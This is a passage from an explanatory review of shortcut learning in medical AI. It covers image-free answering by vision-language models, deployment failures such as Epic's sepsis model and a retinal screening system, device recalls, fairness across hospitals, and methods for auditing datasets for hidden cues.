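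Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For three models on MedXpertQA-MM, this left 514 of the 2,000 questions and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 77.8% to 52.3%. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³). Many of the deleted questions may therefore have been sound, and Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned test only for comparing the models used to clean it.

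A detailed explanation does not prove that a model used the image. In 2024, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* reported that GPT-4V gave flawed reasoning for 35.5% of the NEJM questions it answered correctly, most often in its description of the image. In one example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the open model InternVL3-38B traced a mass to the pituitary gland both when the image was unrelated to the question and when it was blank.

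### Models from the second half of 2026

Gu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5 in their option experiments, and Asadi and colleagues tested none newer than GPT-5.2 in their experiments on invented images. More recent models may be more cautious about missing images. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. When they replaced the scan with a plain grey picture in 183 cases, no model reported the finding, and each asked for a better image. This test differed slightly from the earlier experiment because the rules listed that request as a possible reply, and the models received a grey picture instead of no picture.

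The same models did much worse when only the relevant part of the image was missing. The researchers took 219 images with a visible lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and used software to fill in the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. A model that reads the image should stop reporting the finding after the first edit but not after the second. Their measure is

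gap = (share of erased images without a reported finding) − (share of control images without a reported finding).

A perfect reader scores 1, while a model that always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing scores 0.

| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Finding still reported after erasure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 0.342 |
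| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |

Some of these reports may have been right, because about half of the questions asked only whether there was any abnormality, and the image may still have contained a different one. The erasures were also imperfect. Two specialists, each reading images from their own field, checked 36 edited images and still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so leftover traces of the lesion do not explain the whole result. The true rate is uncertain because this estimate uses only 20 images, each checked by one specialist.

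Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images of this kind, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present. This improvement did not carry over to unedited images. On 103 pairs of frames, each pair from one patient's colonoscopy and with a polyp in only one frame, the model did no better than the one it was built from.

### When the written case is enough

Doctors also use the patient's history, so a correct answer without the image can come from sound reasoning. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* (2024), physicians correctly diagnosed about 40% of cases from the text alone and 79% with the images, while GPT-4o improved from 71% to 85%. When the text is informative, 20% is clearly too low a score to expect without the image. *IMCBench* (2026) found that removing the patient's record reduced the safety of models' answers about as much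 as removing the image did.

Some tests depend on images more than others. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations from China, the leading models scored between 23 and 35 on text alone, and adding the patients' images raised their scores by 14 to 20 points.

Replacing the wrong options can show whether a model that answers without the image is reasoning from the patient's history or guessing by elimination. Removing the image can't show this, because both methods still work without it. Suppose a case describes fever, cough and rust-coloured sputum, and the wrong options change from other lung diseases to a broken wrist, glaucoma, gout and a kidney stone. A model that reasons from the history will find "pneumonia" more easily, so its score without the image should rise, while a model that relied on hints in the original options will lose them and fall towards chance.

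GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance on this control, but Gu and colleagues ran it only on the 175 questions whose text gave no help. We therefore still don't know how much of the model's 82.9% score on JAMA without images came from sound inference. Some of it could have come from the answer options alone, since Wang and colleagues trained a program to guess from the options and it got 51.7% of JAMA questions right, compared with 25% by chance. They advise test makers to publish scores for the full question, the question without its image, the image without the question text, and the options alone.

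## What happens when the assumption fails in use

Tests use data already collected, but a hospital's scanners, patients and staff habits keep changing after it installs a model. Any of these changes can make a hidden assumption false, and the harm depends partly on whether anyone notices.

False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases. When a model flags a healthy patient, a doctor usually checks the scan and finds nothing wrong. But doctors may have no reason to look again at a sick patient the model has cleared, and another department may find the disease months later.

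### Why confidence scores may not warn anyone

Many models report a probability of disease, and staff might expect it to become less certain when a model is used in conditions it was not trained for. The invented hospital with the portable X-ray machine shows why this may not happen. Of its 175 patients with portable scans, 85 had pneumonia, so a model that had learned only to recognise the machine would give every patient with a portable scan a probability of 49%. Of the other 825 patients, 15 had pneumonia, so it would give each of those patients about 2%. If staff then began to use the portable machine for half of all patients, ill or not, the model would still report the same two probabilities.

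| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for a portable scan | 49% | 49% |
| Patients with portable scans who have pneumonia | 49% | 10% |
| Model's probability for any other scan | 2% | 2% |
| Patients with other scans who have pneumonia | 2% | 10% |
| Alarms per 1,000 patients | 175 | 500 |
| Missed cases, of 100 | 15 | 50 |

The probabilities stay the same because the model calculates them from the cue that has stopped working. Staff would probably notice that alarms had nearly tripled, but not that the model was missing 35 more cases. If the hospital stopped using the portable machine instead, the model would give every patient a probability of 2% and never raise an alarm.

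Some systems can abstain when an image is unlike their training data. This is a sensible precaution because, as *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (2026) warns, software that must always give an answer may give a wrong one when an image contains an unknown pattern. Abstaining would not help at this hospital, though, because the training data included many portable scans. The new scans resemble those, and only the mix of patients being scanned has changed.

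### New equipment and poor images

A new scanner or software update changes the images. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* (2026), a review of work on kidney tumours, cites an MRI model that did worse on other manufacturers' scanners than on GE's. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed models across hospitals and found that they lost up to 24% in specificity on external data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. Staff may notice this kind of loss, because it consists mostly of extra false alarms.

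New equipment can also make the probabilities themselves unreliable, as it did for one of the two retinal models that D'Amour and colleagues compared.

Google's retinal screening system had a different problem in Thailand, where nurses in busy clinics could not always take photographs as good as those it had been trained on. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 clinics used it to look for diabetic retinopathy, drawing on interviews with nurses and observation of their work. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, while patients otherwise waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading.

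Google designed the system to reject images below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, which could mean missing work or finding transport. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and some wasted time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused more delay. A nurse at one clinic said that only ten patients were screened in the first two hours.

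This failure mostly caused inconvenience, and everyone in the clinic could see it because the system returned no result instead of a guess. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. Such a quality check protects against blur and darkness, but a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong even when the image is sharp.

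The system remained accurate in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image as a safety measure. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study left out people who already had a diagnosis of severe retinopathy and those whose eyes the nurses could not photograph, so it does not show how the system would perform on them.

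### Different patients

A hospital's patients may differ from those in the test, and may change as the local population ages or a nearby clinic closes. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how such differences affect attempts to make models fair. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the finding to detect, the training method and the patient attribute to protect, and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

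Unfairness was measured as the gap between two groups of patients in the rate of missed disease. On the Boston data, ordinarily trained models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Gaps tended to be larger when the patient's group was easier to read from the model. In models that recognise X-rays without any abnormality, the correlation between how easily age could be read and the size of the age gap was 0.82. This suggests that the models relied on age but does not prove it.

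Several corrections worked at the home site. One method gave more weight in training to particular groups of patients. Another, called DANN, trained the network so that a second network could not predict a patient's group from the first one's internal representation. In detecting an enlarged heart, such methods closed a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults with little change in AUROC. Corrections also reduced unfairness on photographs of skin and the retina, but the tests at other sites covered only chest X-rays.

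Fairness did not reliably carry over to those sites. Across 16 combinations of finding and attribute, models with a higher AUROC in Boston consistently had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere varied widely. It was 0.98 for age in detecting pleural effusion and −0.50 for sex and race together in detecting pneumothorax, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

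One model trained in California to recognise normal X-rays wrongly cleared almost the same share of sick men as sick women there. In Boston, that share rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

A developer often has to choose a model without seeing the next hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing over 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and attribute. Picking the model from which the attribute was hardest to read led to a smaller average gap elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap at home. Among the training methods, DANN did best on average. One plausible reason is that a model can balance its errors at home by using an attribute in a way that suits the local patients, and this balance is lost when the link between attribute and disease changes. A model that hardly encodes the attribute has less to lose. (The reported p-values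 are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they come from comparing resampled averages, so they say little about how large the benefit is.)

Staff would be unlikely to notice such a gap. Each doctor sees too few errors to compare groups, and a hospital that monitored only the overall AUROC would find nothing unusual. The model's probabilities might not help either. Yang and colleagues found that, among models for recognising normal X-rays, those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A reported 80% could therefore correspond to different actual frequencies in young and old patients.

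### Use earlier in the course of care

A model tested on patients already in treatment may be of little use before treatment begins, as in the chest drain example. The best-measured example uses hospital records instead of images. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

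*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so it rarely alerted doctors to delayed treatment.

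The two evaluations defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

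A later University of Michigan study tested the model using only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. The model did no better than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). HealthITAnalytics gives a figure of about 53% for data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the data reflect the clinician's suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the score goes up once those orders enter the record. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor.

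Ward staff would find this failure hard to see because a late alert looks like a correct one. The patient does have sepsis and the doctor agrees, so staff may come to trust a model that mostly confirms what they already think. A high score would not reveal the problem, since the doctor's own orders helped produce it. Staff could more easily notice the false alarms, since the model sent an alert for nearly one patient in five and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

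Performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

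Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version's main fault therefore seems largely fixed.

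The second version still needs checking at each hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Predictions are also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

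### When the model changes what doctors do

A model's predictions may change what doctors do, and this can alter the data later used to judge the model. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient might then count as a correct prediction. The effect was probably small, because Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common after the second version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first. But their definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who would benefit most from an early warning.

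A model that works well can look worse than it is. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

A model is most dangerous when following its advice takes away the care that made its predictions true. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight.

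The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% without it, and that 11% of all patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, well below average. If doctors sent them home because of that prediction, 20% would die. An ordinary internal test would not show the danger, because the asthma patients in the test set had received intensive care too. The model's predictions would also have high confidence, because the pattern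 in its training data was strong and real.

Doctors could see that the written rule was absurd, but the same pattern would have been much harder to find inside a neural network. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had learned it, the networks surely had too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care. The project used logistic regression instead, where anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

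Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate model that people could still read. The model learned the same rule about asthma, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk. No one on the original project had noticed either of these two patterns. The researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more intensive care.

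### Recalls and injuries

Recall records give some idea of how often medical AI products fail in use. According to MedTech Dive, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to November 2024, of which 60 (about 6%) accounted for 182 recall events. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled products had no clinical validation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

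Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, with recalls more likely when information about supporting clinical studies was missing. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times that of other devices. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.97 to 10.71, and just includes the possibility of no difference.

Neither result shows how many recalls involved a shortcut. A "diagnostic error" might be a programming mistake, a faulty measurement or a model that depended on the wrong cue. The link with missing clinical studies is only a correlation, and products without such studies may differ from others in many ways. Recalls probably undercount shortcuts, because a manufacturer can recall a product only after somebody recognises a fault, and people may not notice when a model misses a few more cases after a change of scanner.

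An injury report about one patient can establish that a model missed a tumour, but not why. To show that a shortcut was responsible, investigators would have to run further tests on the model.

Clear public evidence that a shortcut in an imaging model injured a particular patient is very rare, if it exists at all. The best-known cases don't provide it. Researchers found the pneumonia and hip fracture shortcuts in experiments, and the asthma rule was never used in patient care. Hospitals did rely on Epic's first sepsis model, but the 2021 study measured missed cases and late antibiotics, not deaths caused by the model. There is strong evidence that shortcuts change predictions, but how much harm they have done is unknown. Injury reports would be few whether harm is rare or is common but hard to trace.

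### Stable cues and successful trials

A model that relies on a cue other than the disease can still be useful. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they receive, and asthma patients do receive intensive care. The prediction stays true as long as nobody uses it to decide on treatment. Doctors deciding whom to admit need a repaired model, because they must know the risk without that care.

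Patient attributes can also be legitimate information. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which directly affects the risk of breast cancer. They argue that a model should rely on such an attribute as much as its causal effect warrants. Race is harder to judge because it may affect disease only indirectly, for example through income. That link can differ between places and change over time. They would leave the decision to the people who deploy the model.

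A cue is reasonably safe if the hospital has reason to expect it to stay stable and acting on the model's output will not change it.

A randomised trial can show that a model helps patients without showing which cues it uses. The strongest example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

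Women were randomly assigned to have their scans read with or without AI. The two groups therefore differed only by chance in age, health and the machines that scanned them, so the higher detection rate must come from the AI-supported reading. If the software used a shortcut, the result already includes its effect, and the reading still improved on balance.

A trial measures how much a model helps doctors, which an AUROC does not. A model that only recognised whether an X-ray was taken on a portable machine could pass an external test but would probably show no benefit in a trial.

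The Swedish result applies to the women, equipment, software version and reading routine in the trial. Another country may invite younger women, use different mammography machines or have one radiologist read each scan instead of two. The software may well work there if it relies on real signs of cancer, but the trial does not establish this. Random assignment balances the two groups only within the trial, so the result gives no information about a scanner that was used for neither group. The software could also do worse for a small group of women without noticeably changing the average.

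Conditions can change in Sweden too. If a clinic replaces its machines or the manufacturer updates the software, the trial remains good evidence about the old combination, and the clinic has to judge whether the new one is similar enough for the results to apply. Within months, it can compare recall and cancer detection rates from before and after the change, but cancers that the new combination misses may not appear until the next screening round or later.

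## Auditing the dataset

Developers can audit a dataset for shortcuts before they train a clinical model on it. They can use the scans, their labels and the hospital's notes on each scan to check whether a cue such as the scanner correlates with the diagnosis. They can also audit the test data to see whether a model could have scored well by relying on such a cue.

### Utility and detectability

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring two properties of every attribute recorded with the images. Utility is how much the attribute tells about the label, and detectability is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. An attribute needs both to serve as a shortcut. For example, a clinic's billing code may predict cancer well, but a model that receives only the photograph can't use the code unless it is detectable in the photograph.

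The formula for utility comes from information theory:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Y is the label, A is the attribute, and MI is mutual information. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit if half the patients have cancer and 0 if all of them do. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the attribute.

Take an invented set of 1,000 skin photographs, 500 of melanomas and 500 of harmless moles. A ruler appears in 400 of the melanoma photographs and 100 of the others. Without further information, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. Among the 500 photographs with a ruler, 80% show melanoma, which leaves 0.722 bits. Among the 500 without one, 20% do, which also leaves 0.722. The ruler's utility is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. (A model that reported melanoma whenever it saw a ruler would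 have an AUROC of 0.80.)

Utility doesn't show which class an attribute is associated with. If the rulers lay beside 400 of the moles and 100 of the melanomas, utility would still be 0.278. A developer comparing a training set with an external test set should therefore check the counts too, because rulers could have equal utility in both sets but be associated with melanomas in one and moles in the other.

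To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They split the dataset into parts, usually three, and predict the attribute in each part with a network trained on the others. This gives every image a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it.

### Why the label has to be held fixed

A network can correctly predict that a photograph contains a ruler by detecting melanoma, without detecting the ruler itself. Its accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of how detectable the rulers are. The table compares two networks on the invented photographs. The first detects every melanoma but no rulers, while the second detects rulers imperfectly and makes a mistake in one photograph in five.

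| Photographs | Number | First network reports a ruler | Second network reports a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Melanoma without ruler | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Mole with ruler | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Mole without ruler | 400 | 0 | 80 |

Both networks classify 800 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. Each predicts a ruler in 400 of the 500 photographs that have one and in 100 of the 500 that don't, so any measure calculated from these totals is the same for both.

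The difference appears when we look at melanomas and moles separately. Among melanomas, the first network reports a ruler every time, whether there is one or not. The second reports one in 80% of the photographs with a ruler and 20% of those without. Pavlak and colleagues capture this with the conditional mutual information:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

Â is the network's prediction of the attribute. For the first network, both terms are zero because its prediction never varies among patients with the same diagnosis. The second network predicts a ruler in 340 of the 500 melanoma photographs, which gives an entropy of 0.904 bits. Knowing whether a ruler is present lowers this to 0.722 bits. The entropies are the same for the moles, so the difference is 0.18 bits.

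Pavlak and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in trained networks. They invented an attribute for a set of skin photographs and assigned it more often to malignant cases, without changing the images. When the association was reasonably strong, networks predicted the invented attribute well above chance, while the conditional measure stayed indistinguishable from zero.

Holding the label fixed is right only when the disease causes the appearance of the image, as it usually does in diagnosis. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) extends the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT, and there the causation can run the other way. For example, a patient's condition on admission influences whether the patient later dies. Suppose that injury and infection each raise the risk of death but are unrelated to each other. Among patients who died, those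 without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, because something else must have caused their deaths. Comparing only patients with the same outcome would therefore make injury and infection look related, so G-AUDIT leaves the label out of the calculation in such cases.

In the diagnostic case, G-AUDIT trains a separate attribute network for each label, one on melanomas and one on moles. The preprint then describes pooling all the predictions before measuring detectability, which may reintroduce the label's influence. Without using the images, each network could give the most common answer in its group ("ruler" for melanomas, "none" for moles), and together they would again be right 80% of the time. Balanced training can discourage this, but calculating the information within each group, as in the 2023 formula, prevents such answers from counting as detectability.

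### Tests with planted cues

To check that the measures detect real cues, Pavlak and colleagues planted some in 7,387 magnified photographs of skin from HAM10000, a public collection from two sites. One cue was random noise, which they made fainter and fainter. At a strength of 0.05 on their scale, a network still detected it perfectly. At 0.01, the AUROC for detecting it fell to 0.71 and the conditional measure was only 0.05 out of 1, but this was still more than chance would produce. At 0.001, neither measure detected the noise.

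To estimate what chance alone would produce, they swapped the attribute's values between similar cases and recalculated the measure many times. The test identified the cue as visible in 32 of 36 combinations of planted cue and strength of association. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which hardly affected the clinical models.

The researchers also used the planted cues to test whether utility and detectability predict harm. They trained models to recognise malignant lesions and tested them on images in which the cue was reversed, so that every benign lesion had it and no malignant one did. Models lost more AUROC when the cue had greater utility in training. Among cues of equal utility, the more detectable ones caused larger losses (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80). This supports ranking attributes by utility first and then by detectability.

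### What ranked highest

Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the photograph as the attribute of most concern in HAM10000, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings. They left age, sex and the lesion's location on the body out of the ranking because all three are clinically relevant.

Drenkow and colleagues then audited ISIC 2019, a larger collection with 25,331 training photographs. Both measures are rescaled to a maximum of 1 and corrected for matches expected by chance.

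| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of an image file can indicate cancer because it can reveal which camera or clinic the photograph came from, and clinics differ in how many cancers they see. The researchers had shrunk every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before the audit, so the networks had no direct access to the original height. Something in the picture, perhaps the look of a particular camera, still indicated that height.

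Skin colour was fairly easy to detect in this collection but had no utility, so a model would gain nothing from it. It had ranked second in HAM10000. An audit's result therefore applies only to one dataset and one task, and a developer who adds photographs from another clinic has to repeat the audit. Changing only the task takes little extra work, because the developer can reuse the attribute predictions with the new labels.

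By the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's errors, sex (0.736) seemed easier to detect than image width (0.510). The corrected measure reverses this order, presumably because it accounts for correct guesses, which are common with only two sexes to choose from.

The text audit used 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. Each contained a word such as "claims" or "refused", and models had to judge whether the doctor had used it in a way that stigmatised the patient. In two of the three tasks, one about whether patients follow advice and the other about how they look and behave, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model might therefore learn which department wrote the note. This could still lead to unequal treatment, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

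A third audit covered 34,386 intensive care records. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether a value is missing can depend on the hospital's routine for ordering tests as well as on the patient's condition.

The preprint came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and by July 2026 it had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). Press coverage, including The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* in August 2026, illustrated the method with a cancer clinic that places rulers in its photographs and a general clinic that doesn't. But rulers were not among the seven attributes in the ISIC audit, and the evidence on them comes from the 2023 paper.

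### How much a model could lose

A utility of 0.05 means little to a doctor. To make it easier to interpret, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed corner of the image. At first, the mark matches the label in every case. They then make it wrong in a growing share of cases, which lowers its utility, and train a clinical model at each level. They test each model twice, once with the mark distributed as in training and once with the mark contradicting every label.

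AUROC differed by about 0.2 between the two tests when an attribute's utility matched that of the top three skin attributes. Even a modest correlation can cause such a loss. In a collection with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a mark that matched the label in only 63% of photographs would have a utility of about 0.05.

Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound. For a single attribute it is pessimistic, because image height is harder for a model to detect than a watermark, and hardly any clinic would reverse a cue in every patient. But a dataset can contain several shortcuts, and the estimate for one does not limit how much performance a model might lose if they all failed together.

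### Labels that the image cannot show

Researchers can also audit a dataset without a list of attributes by using a negative control, in which they train a network to predict something the images can't plausibly show. If the network succeeds, the images must contain cues unrelated to anatomy or disease, and a diagnostic model trained on them could use those cues too.

The best-known example is a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports* by Hill, Koback and Schilling, which used over 25,000 knee X-rays (Medical Economics, 2024) from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US research project. Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that a standard network learned to predict whether patients avoided refried beans, with an AUROC of 0.63, and whether they avoided beer, with 0.73.

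Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers traced the predictions to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and the markers that clinics place on their images. A network could also learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre from knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy.

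Recognising the centre may go a long way towards explaining the result for beans, because eating habits differ between regions. If 60% of patients at one centre avoided refried beans and 35% did at another of the same size, a network that recognised only the centre would score 0.63. (These percentages are invented.)

Beer drinking is a less convincing control. Men and women differ in how much beer they drink and in bone size, so some of the 0.73 may come from real anatomy. The invisible attribute in Data AUDIT had a similar problem, because networks predicted it through its link to the diagnosis. A good control label should be unrelated to anything the image legitimately shows, but few facts about a patient meet that standard in practice.

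Even so, the control provides a baseline for other claims. An AUROC of 0.70 for predicting some unexpected condition from knee X-rays would be a weaker result than the one for beer. Hill told Dartmouth Health that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when models are used to discover new patterns.

Removing the cues one at a time helped only a little. When the team prevented a network from learning one cue, the network learned another that it had not used before. A developer who crops out the markers at the edge of an X-ray should repeat the negative control before assuming the problem is solved.

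A failed control does not show which cue a diagnostic model would use, or whether it would use any. A score of 0.5 does not rule out shortcuts in the dataset either, because a shortcut can help distinguish arthritic knees from healthy ones without helping distinguish beer drinkers from other patients.

### Scrambling the image

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to estimate how a model will score at another hospital without using any external data. Neither a ranking of attributes nor a negative control predicts this score. The researchers train the same type of network twice, once on the normal images and once on copies with all the pixels shuffled randomly.

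A scrambled X-ray has no ribs, heart or lungs. It keeps only its histogram, the number of pixels at each level of brightness. That depends partly on the machine and its settings, so if a network can still predict the disease, Ong Ly and colleagues attribute its success to the way the hospital acquired the images. They then subtract that success from the normal score:

estimated external AUROC = normal AUROC − scrambled AUROC + 0.5

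The estimate adds 0.5 because a network that learned nothing from the scrambled images would score 0.5, and the estimate should then equal the normal score. For chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the normal score is 0.85 and the scrambled-image score is 0.63, so the estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72.

The study covered 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. Besides X-rays and CT scans, the datasets included electrocardiograms (ECGs), lung sounds and discharge summaries. The researchers shuffled the words and letters in the summaries. The table shows seven of the 11 pairs of training and external data. Some values in the table differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.

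| Data | Normal | Scrambled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart conditions on ECG | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
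| Readmission from discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The normal scores were on average 0.20 higher than the external ones, which the paper reports as an overestimate of up to 20%. The corrected scores were on average 0.04 too low, which is the basis for the claim that the method comes within 4%. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average. The average absolute error of the corrected scores was about 0.05 across the 11 pairs, and the error for the ECGs was 0.18. In three pairs, the corrected score was no more accurate than the uncorrected one.

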